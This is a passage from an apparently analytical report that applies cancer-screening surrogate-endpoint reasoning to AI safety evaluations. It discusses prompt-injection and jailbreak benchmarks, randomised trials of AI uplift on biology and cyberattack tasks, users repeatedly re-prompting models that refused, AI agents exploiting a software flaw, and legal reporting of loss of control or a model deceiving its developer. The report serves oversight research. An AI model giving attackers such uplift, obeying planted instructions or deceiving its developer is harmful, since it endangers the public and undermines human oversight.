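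In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured how often this misleads researchers. They simulated sets of ten trials with 20,000 people in each group and ran the usual regression, which treats each trial's estimates as exact. When screening had no effect in any trial, the regression still showed a statistically significant link between the two effects in 94% of the sets. When screening always cut late-stage cancers by an eighth but prevented no deaths, it showed one in 86%. When the effects varied from trial to trial but had no true relationship to each other, the false-positive rate was 17%, and it fell to 7% with 100,000 people in each group. Giving more weight to larger trials does not remove the bias. Long and colleagues recommend using such regressions only when the model accounts for the uncertainty in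 each trial. They also re-examined the ovarian cancer trials and found that they provide little information either way, although an earlier meta-analysis of them had concluded that late stage might be a suitable surrogate.

The simulations also show that a trial can fail to detect a fall in deaths even when the surrogate is perfect. In that case, Sasieni and colleagues found that a trial had a 76% chance of detecting the effect on late-stage cancers but only a 37% chance of detecting the effect on deaths. Many trials would therefore show a clear improvement in stage but not in mortality, even though screening worked. So UKCTOCS, the ovarian cancer trial in which stage improved but deaths did not measurably fall, does not by itself prove that stage is a bad surrogate.

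Even excellent data from past trials may not be enough to show that a surrogate will predict the outcome in a new programme. Suppose a test reduces deaths by 30% among people who take it. A trial with 40% uptake will find 12% fewer deaths, and one with 80% uptake will find 24% fewer. Across many such trials, uptake would predict the benefit almost perfectly. Now suppose a new programme achieves 90% uptake, but its clinics are so overloaded that patients wait months for a diagnosis and get it no sooner than they would have from symptoms. The programme would save nobody despite its higher uptake.

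Sasieni and colleagues propose instead to identify the reasons a surrogate might fail to predict the outcome, and to test each one separately. Researchers would first use cancer registries to check that late-stage patients die much more often than early-stage ones, and that late-stage cancers account for a large share of deaths. As a rough guide, Sasieni and colleagues suggest that five-year fatality should be at least 30 percentage points higher for late-stage patients, and that late-stage cancers should account for at least half of deaths.

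Next, researchers would give the screening test to patients newly diagnosed in the ordinary way, and follow them. If patients whose cancers the test can detect die sooner than others at the same stage, counting late-stage cancers will overstate the benefit. This could happen with blood tests such as Galleri, because tumours that shed a lot of DNA tend to be more dangerous. Researchers could then predict deaths from both the stage and the test result, instead of just counting late-stage cancers. Once a pilot programme is running, they would compare survival among screened and unscreened patients and monitor delays and the quality of treatment.

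None of these studies needs a completed mortality trial, although the randomised trial would still follow people long enough to count deaths. The thresholds are arbitrary, as Sasieni and colleagues acknowledge, but the approach avoids a problem that Webb and colleagues had noticed in the older method. By the time that method has enough trials to validate a surrogate, researchers already know whether the screening saves lives.

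### When accuracy is enough

Not every new test needs its own outcome trial. In 2006 Lord, Irwig and Simes argued that accuracy studies can be enough when trials have already shown that treatment works in the cases the new test finds. If a new test is safer or cheaper than an old one and detects the same cases, patients will get the same treatment and should benefit as much. The argument is harder to make when the new test is more sensitive, because trials may not have tested the treatment on the extra cases it finds.

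Health researchers call this linked evidence. One study shows that the test is accurate, another shows that the treatment works, and together they support a conclusion about outcomes. This approach succeeded in bowel cancer screening. Trials had shown that an older stool test for hidden blood reduced deaths, and a newer one, the faecal immunochemical test, replaced it without direct evidence on mortality. Webb and colleagues explain that more people were willing to take the new test and that a larger share of its positive results were true. It targeted the same cancers and growths, which doctors already knew how to treat.

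MRI scans for women with breast cancer are a less clear case. They find tumours that ordinary imaging misses, and some women have more extensive surgery as a result. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* that this change in treatment does not show that the women do better. The extra tumours may be less dangerous than those that doctors already treat, and a false positive may lead to an unnecessary mastectomy. To justify the scans without an outcome trial, one would need to know that women with these extra tumours have a higher risk of recurrence and that more surgery reduces it.

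The same reasoning can justify some AI evaluations. Suppose an evaluation reveals an unknown flaw in a web browser, and the browser's maker fixes it. Nobody needs a randomised trial to show that the fix closes that particular route of attack. A cheap set of automated tasks could likewise replace an expensive red-teaming exercise if both reliably flagged the same models. But the stool test could be compared with an older test that trials had shown to save lives, and AI evaluators have no such test for biological weapons or loss of control. A new evaluation that flags the same models as an old one should have the same benefit, but nobody has measured the benefit of the old one.

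### Do the benchmarks measure one thing?

For misuse of AI, the chain runs from a benchmark score to human uplift, then to an attempted attack, then to harm. The score has to measure something definite before it can predict anything else.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether four safety benchmarks for AI agents could stand in for one another. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether those actions were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it handles. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks. They ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

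R-Judge's main score can reward a model for answering "unsafe" every time, without assessing the records. The score, F1, combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*π* ÷ (1 + *π*). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so such a model scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The models are no longer current, but the flaw is in the scoring and would affect newer ones too.

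The benchmarks also ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of 18 on AgentHarm, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, the lowest figure of any model. This may be partly because AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a weak model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so Wang and colleagues don't regard the disagreement as proof that any of them is bad. But a developer could choose a different model depending on which benchmark they used.

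They also nearly drew a wrong conclusion from a small sample. With seven models, safety on AgentHarm seemed to trade off against specificity on R-Judge (correlation −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

The strongest link found to an outside measure was between AgentHarm and a test of whether jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training, work on models. The correlation was 0.72 among 19 models, after adjusting for general knowledge. Some agreement is to be expected, since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but neither measures real harm.

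Averaging several benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. HELM Safety, a widely known suite, combines five benchmarks into one number. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined whether that number reflects a single trait, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and found that several traits predicted models' answers far better than one. Two models with the same average could therefore be dangerous in different ways. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, recommends borrowing methods from safety engineering and illustrates how to translate scores into deployment risk, which still requires data on what happens after deployment.

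### From scores to uplift

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a framework for measuring harmful uplift directly. Its main measure, *U*, is people's performance on a task with an AI model divided by people's performance without one. A ratio of 1 means the model did not help. The ratio is infinite when people without the model cannot do the task at all, and this counts as a warning in its own right under the framework. The framework also includes a third group in which the model works alone, to show whether people contribute anything beyond passing on its answers.

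The framework lists nine published evaluations of people attempting harmful or closely related tasks with AI. Five of them give ratios, nine in total, ranging from 0.94 for teams planning biological attacks to 2.5 for people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons with Claude Opus 4. All nine ratios are below 5, the framework's example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. But most of the tasks end with a written plan or an answer. Active Site, a research organisation, has since run a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work.

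Because such studies take months, researchers under the framework would predict uplift from benchmark scores. They would fit a regression to past studies, use it to estimate *U* for each new model, and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the estimate passed a threshold. Nobody could fit this regression reliably to nine ratios from different tasks and scoring methods. It would also need new data as models improved, because a relationship found in weak models might not hold for strong ones.

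The tasks that researchers can ethically give people also differ from the ones they worry about. The framework proposes validating proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that resemble dangerous ones. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of proxy and target tasks and calculate the correlation between the two uplifts. This is the right kind of correlation because it compares effects with effects, as the screening meta-analysis did.

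The suggested minimum correlation, however, is only 0.25. At that level, uplift on the proxy accounts for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target. If both follow a normal distribution, above-average uplift on the proxy comes with above-average uplift on the target 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The main text of the paper gives a stricter example, in which the proxy explains more than 25% of the variation, which requires a correlation above 0.5. At 0.5, the 58% rises to 67%, and at the 0.69 from the screening trials, it would be 74%.

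A worked example in the paper uses a safe protein-synthesis task as a proxy for drafting a plan to acquire dangerous biological materials. It rates their similarity at 0.78 and calculates an 88% chance that the proxy would meet the minimum. The numbers behind this calculation are illustrative, and they make the minimum easy to meet. If the similarity were zero and the other numbers stayed the same, the proxy would still have a 68% chance. The target is also only a written plan, several steps short of an attack.

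### From uplift to harm

Much less is known about whether uplift leads to attempted attacks. Developers can see some attempts to misuse the models they host, but not what people do with open-weight ones. No published study appears to compare the uplift different models give with the number of people who try to use them for attacks. If hardly any novices want to carry out an attack, even a finding of large uplift would be an overdiagnosis.

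Cybersecurity has the most data on the last link, between attempts and harm. Investigators record many successful intrusions, but they often don't learn about failed ones or whether the attacker used AI. Biological attacks are so rare that researchers have instead asked experts to forecast how uplift would change the risk of an outbreak.

Even a good correlation along this chain could mislead a developer. Suppose that models with higher refusal rates are used in fewer attacks, much as patients with earlier-stage cancer die less often. If a developer trains its model to refuse more, attackers may switch to another model, and the total number of attacks may stay the same. Refusal rates would then predict which models attackers use, but not whether raising one model's rate reduces attacks overall.

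### What it would take to validate an AI surrogate

Kaur, who also applies surrogate theory to AI, states that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Testing this for an AI evaluation would require a set of comparisons in which some organisations or regions have a safeguard and similar ones do not, preferably by random assignment. Each comparison would have to measure the change in both the surrogate, such as the success rate of simulated attacks, and real harm. The safeguards would also have to vary in strength, because if they all had the same effect, researchers could not tell how changes in the surrogate relate to changes in harm.

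Each comparison would need many harmful events. By a standard formula, a trial with two equal groups needs about 630 events in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. The smaller trials that Long and colleagues simulated had roughly that many deaths each, but the usual method still produced too many false positives when applied to sets of ten trials.

AI equivalents of some of the separate checks that Sasieni and colleagues recommend for cancer could start sooner. One of their checks is what share of deaths comes from late-stage cancers. Incident investigators could similarly measure what share of AI-assisted harm comes from models that evaluations had flagged. If most attackers use models below every threshold, restricting the flagged ones can prevent only a little of the harm. Developers could also publish how long it takes to get from a positive test result to a working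 safeguard, which corresponds to the wait between screening and treatment. Both checks need incident records that name the model, which victims and investigators often cannot identify.

These checks could rule out a bad surrogate, but they would not show how much harm a given change in a test score prevents. The 57 screening trials could address that question for cancer because the disease is common, doctors record deaths from it, and one person's screening hardly affects another person's tumour. Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to count, but developers usually release a model to everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group, and an attacker blocked by a safeguard in one place can go elsewhere. Biological attacks are too rare for even one such trial.

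## Randomised trials of AI assistance in biology and cyberattack tasks

Real attacks may be too rare to count, but researchers can still measure uplift in randomised trials. They give people a safe task that requires similar skills, and choose at random who gets an AI model and who has only the internet. There are few such trials, and the largest used models from 2025 that newer ones have surpassed.

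### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site ran the largest published trial of this kind in biology between June and August 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

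All participants had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks, which together model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

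The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

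The last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted afterwards, because so few people had finished. The model combines all five tasks and adjusts for each task's difficulty and each person's ability, so results on the easier tasks help to estimate the effect on the harder ones. Under this model, there is an 86% probability that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind, and an increase of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely.

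AI seems to have helped people get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. These results are far from independent, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also passed the first five. In a model of each person's overall progress, the probability that AI helped was 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

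The result for growing cells is statistically significant only among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025, against 0.059 for all participants). Excluding people who attended fewer weakens randomisation's protection against bias, as it would in a screening trial, though the groups stayed the same size, with 64 regular attenders in each.

### What nine successes can rule out

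Nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect. If AI doubled a novice's chance of finishing, the AI group would still have four or fewer of the nine successes about one time in seven, by a rough calculation.

The designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had also expected AI to more than double the completion rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

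The trial is good evidence against the most alarming possibility, that AI in mid-2025 turned most novices into competent virologists, because about 95% of the participants who had AI did not finish. It is weak evidence against AI having doubled novices' chance of finishing, and doubling even a small risk could matter a great deal.

### A much larger effect on written questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and computer tasks instead of laboratory work. The study, by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had 57 participants, who were given up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. It used models of the same generation as those in Active Site's study.

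Accuracy was about 5% without AI and more than 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It is the odds of being right with AI divided by the odds without it, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The table shows four of the ten tasks, with scores for experts who used the internet but no AI.

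| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 17% | 78% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% | – |

Zhang and colleagues used looser controls than Active Site. They randomly assigned the 47 people with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI, but the other ten participants alternated between the two in a fixed order. A few participants also noticed that some of the questions were online. These weaknesses could have distorted the estimate, but they hardly explain the gap between scores of 41% and 10%.

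AI probably did help novices more on paper than in the laboratory, though the tasks and participants differed too much for a strict comparison. Starting from an accuracy of 5%, the confidence interval for the odds ratio in the written tasks (2.63 to 6.87) corresponds to accuracy 2.4 to 5.3 times as high with AI. That barely overlaps with the range for Active Site's pooled estimate (0.74 to 2.62), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

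### Why questions overstate the help

Someone who can answer a written test question correctly would still have to do the laboratory work, much of which depends on skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

Time may also have narrowed the gap. A person with AI gets an explanation in seconds, but over eight weeks a person without it can find the same explanation elsewhere and learn from failed attempts. The Long-Form Virology result fits this. Zhang and colleagues gave all the human participants the key scientific paper for that task, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. (The evidence is not clean, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.)

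Novices also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. In Active Site's DNA assembly task, models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to find it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

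Some of the drop in performance happens before anyone enters a laboratory. On most of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, the best model working alone did better than novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, models alone scored 61% and novices with AI scored 42%. A developer that tests only the model therefore doesn't measure laboratory uplift directly. Performance fell when novices used AI to answer questions, and fell again when novices used it in the laboratory.

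Question sets are still useful when a model scores low, because a model that can't answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. But METR, in an article by a co-author of the Active Site trial, points out that models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the Active Site trial also had o3, and most of them still failed. When models score this high, the benchmarks can no longer rule out danger, and the trial suggests that the scores aren't enough to establish it.

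### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one without. The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped, because if it made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time.

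After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three successes in the internet group, but the ones it describes add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups. The pilot's observations are more useful than its success counts. An earlier version of ChatGPT, with vision and voice features, repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The model in the final study avoided this, but its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

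AISI has reported more striking results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with using the internet. Producing a protocol is a written task, so this result is close to what Zhang and colleagues found. AISI also says that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. That alone doesn't show that AI helped, because more than half of the internet group in Active Site's trial succeeded at growing cells, a task the trial's designers had expected to be difficult.

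### Simulated cyberattacks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of hacking skills, run at the research institute RAND on behalf of AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks that all had to succeed. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

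AI's effects on completing a whole attack were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, so completion rates for those attacks could not have shown much uplift even if AI had helped.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Active Site's participants also made more progress with AI but did not finish more often. If this pattern holds in real life, AI may first increase the number of people who attempt attacks, and only later the share who succeed. Defenders would then see more failed attempts before they saw more damage.

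Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither figure is statistically significant. Comparing only those who finished may also be unfair, as with survival figures in cancer screening, because AI can change who finishes.

Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those (about one AI user in five) needed three or more further attempts to get help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, 90% of participants gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. RAND's result therefore estimates what people gain from models that sometimes refuse, while Active Site's is closer to what the models can contribute without their filters. Neither trial can show how much uplift the safeguards removed. To measure that, researchers would need to give one group a model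 with its safeguards and another group the same model without them.

### Expert trials with models from 2026

The mid-2025 results are for models that are no longer the best available, and no published trial appears to have repeated Active Site's experiment with newer ones. The most detailed tests of 2026 models with human participants come from Anthropic, and these have involved experts doing tasks on paper.

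In its system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, each enough to make the procedure fail. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet.

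Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the internet group's. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and their average was well above the 1.8 failures that Anthropic had set as its threshold for notable capability. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

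The groups were small and not quite comparable. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using its successor, but they had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours. The card does not mention assigning people to groups at random.

Counting critical failures can still reveal a change that counting successes would miss. Suppose, as a simplification, that critical failures occur independently of one another. The chance that a protocol has none is then e^−*m*, where *m* is the average number per protocol. Reducing the average from 6.6 to 4.3 raises that chance about tenfold, from 0.1% to 1.4%, but a trial with a dozen people in each group would probably record no successes in either case. At an average of 1.8, the chance would be 17%. Success could therefore go from very rare to fairly common within a few model generations, with a fall in critical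 failures as the only warning.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself. They averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the protocols from biologists who used it. People with doctorates added little or nothing to what the model could do alone on this task, so the trial came close to measuring only the model's ability. Laboratory work still requires people, which is why uplift on written tasks and uplift in the laboratory can differ so much.

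Later exercises tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists, with people skilled in using AI and asked them to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist outscored every specialist team. The teams spent 16 hours on plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

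Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the difference in knowledge, and cited it among its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold for novel weapons. With only six teams, chance alone would put non-specialists in the top two places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference. Because no team worked without AI, nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it, or whether the graders' estimate of the time saved was right.

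Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for the next model, Mythos 5.1. It reports that the specialists did slightly better this time, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In separate tests, biology experts typically rated the model as saving them meaningful time, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower.

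On this evidence, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the conclusion but objects that it rests on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed help with chemical weapons. Two rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero. The critique also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks.

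### Are novices the right people to test?

Someone with scientific training can ask better questions and recognise bad answers, so trained people may benefit from a new model before novices do. Past attackers have often had such training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists working on its weapons, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on an American biodefence researcher. If trained people do benefit first, a testing regime that waits for novices to succeed will detect the danger late. No published trial appears to have compared trained biologists with and without AI in a laboratory.

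The case for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 300 million untrained people and 200,000 trained biologists, and the same tiny share of each group would attempt an attack. Raising the novices' chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point would add more successful attacks than raising the biologists' chance from zero to 100%. A trial with a few hundred people could never detect a change that small. Trials of trained people are more useful for early warning, but they can't show how much novices add to the total risk.

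It is also unclear whether novices or more knowledgeable users gain more from the same model. In the RAND trial, the estimated gains were larger for novices. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview also thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. Knowledgeable users of Mythos 5.1 caught errors that others carried into their plans.

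### From a finished task to an attack

Completing a laboratory task is itself a surrogate endpoint. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and divided the work into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that participants who succeeded could have set up a laboratory or carried out a whole project on their own.

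Other parts of the design made the work harder than it would be for a real attacker. Participants could work only 20 hours a week, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and had no personal reason to persist. Because some differences from a real attack made success easier and others made it harder, the 5.2% is weak evidence of what share of would-be attackers would succeed.

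Participants may also have used AI less skilfully than a determined person would. Two in five participants with AI access never uploaded an image, although a model might have detected a problem in a photograph of their cells. But heavier users were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use might not have changed the result.

### Changing models and shifting baselines

AI models can change during a trial, sometimes without notice, whereas the pill in a drug trial stays the same throughout. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running uplift studies. One had noticed that the same model was refusing more requests than before, and could no longer access the earlier version.

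If a model changes for everyone at once, the comparison between the groups remains fair, but the result no longer applies to a single model. Active Site added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before its trial ended. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to the best models available at each point that summer.

It is also hard to keep the control group away from AI. One interviewee pointed out that people in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas anyone with internet access can find a chatbot. Active Site blocked AI tools on the computers it supplied, but four of the 76 people in its internet group admitted to using them occasionally. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions. In general, such use makes AI look less helpful than it is, just as screening looks less effective when people in the control group get screened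 anyway.

Choosing a comparison gets harder as AI spreads into ordinary software. A developer could estimate a new model's marginal risk by comparing it with the best model already available, but a series of such comparisons can miss a large cumulative change, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. If each new model made people 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the one before, a trial of ordinary size would probably miss every one of those increases, yet after five models people would be 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic avoids this problem in its biological assessments by measuring uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. That baseline shows how much AI has changed the risk overall, but not how much the newest model adds.

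*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 rules for such studies, including fixing the model version where possible and monitoring whether the control group uses AI. It also asks researchers to state exactly to whom, to what and when a result applies. For Active Site, that would mean reporting a ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) for novices' completion of the core workflow over eight weeks with access to mid-2025 models, compared with the internet alone. Claims about trained biologists or newer models would need further evidence.

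One of the guidelines' rules suits claims of benefit better than claims of danger. It sets a threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 0.05, because false positives in a young field set a bad precedent. For a trial designed to detect a doubling from 6.6%, this would raise the number of people needed in each group from about 320 to about 540. In trials of the size researchers can fund, the stricter threshold would mostly make real uplift harder to detect. When a trial tests whether a model is dangerous, missing a real effect may be worse than a false positive. However, the guidelines also ask for effect sizes and intervals, which would show readers how much uplift a trial had failed to rule out.

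Romero-Severson and colleagues, by contrast, argue that uplift studies will usually be too small for formal significance tests and should concentrate on recording how and where AI helps. Detailed records would have been valuable in any of these trials, but a developer can't judge from them whether the help matters without a comparison large enough to estimate the effect.

### Cost and timing

According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Staff time was the greater obstacle, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for an eight-week trial.

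METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check the faster tests that developers run before each release. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is relatively cheap. The plan relies on developers being able to tighten safeguards if a trial later reveals a problem, which is possible for closed models but not for open-weight ones.

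## What followed real alarms: misuse records and individual cases

Trials show what people can do with a model under test conditions, but not how many attackers have used one or whether an alarm prevented any attacks. To learn that, researchers depend on records of harm that companies, journalists and governments keep for other purposes.

### What the records count

A count of cases means little without a denominator, the number of people or attempts the cases came from. NordICC reported 375 cancers among 28,217 people. Records of AI misuse usually give only the number of cases, and often only the cases that somebody noticed.

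| Record | What one entry is | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's misuse report | A group of accounts that the company caught | Attempts it missed, and attacks using other companies' models |
| Public incident database | An event that someone submitted, usually from the news | Events that nobody reported or traced to AI |
| Catalogue of exploited flaws | A software flaw that attackers have used | The number of attacks and victims, and usually whether AI was involved |
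| Legal incident report | An event that meets the law's definition | Less serious events |

Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of scams, fraud and other crimes that use AI-generated content, but little systematic data on how common or severe these crimes are.

Exploited software flaws have better records. A newly published flaw usually gets a number in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and several organisations keep shorter catalogues of the flaws that attackers have used. These catalogues list each flaw once, whether criminals used it against one server or ten thousand. The role of AI is usually unknown. One exception is a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed in November 2026. AI agents had used the flaw to take full control of a machine, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers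 Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

### More searching, more recorded harm

For the first half of 2026, CISA catalogued 82 exploited flaws and the security company Flashpoint catalogued 239, according to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 in the catalogue of another company, VulnCheck. All three were tracking the same attackers, yet the largest count is six times the smallest. VulnCheck also runs decoy servers with real flaws. Attackers exploited 61 of the 495 flaws on these decoys, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

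Counts can also rise without any change in what attackers do. The number of recorded exploited flaws grew sharply from 2024. Garrity points out that the rise closely matches the period when three companies began assigning CVE numbers to many more flaws in plugins for WordPress, the website software. Attackers may have been using such flaws for years, but flaws without numbers could not enter the catalogue. Ultrasound scans had a similar effect on South Korea's thyroid cancer figures.

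The same thing can happen when an AI developer improves its monitoring. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model in one year and the developer catches 20% of them. The next year they make 800 attempts and the developer catches 50%. Recorded misuse doubles from 200 cases to 400, although the number of attempts fell by a fifth.

A ratio can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting progress while a problem grows. In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, and the number of exploited flaws rose by 10%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws therefore fell to 1.4%, compared with a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The share of cancers found at a late stage can fall in the same way when screening adds harmless tumours to the total.

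### What the law requires companies to report

Legal reporting duties could make the records more complete. California requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. The National Law Review reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

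Most AI-assisted crime falls outside these rules. The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as harm involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its definition of a critical safety incident also covers injuries and deaths from loss of control or from tampering with a model's parameters, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. If criminals used AI to shut down a small company's network for a week, the developer would probably have nothing to report.

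Outside researchers will not see the reports that companies do file. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain them through records requests, but legislators and the governor may receive versions with trade secrets removed. The state must also produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals. The first is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

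Even the full reports may not connect an alarm to its outcome. The law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the developer to state whether an evaluation had flagged the model or which safeguards were in place.

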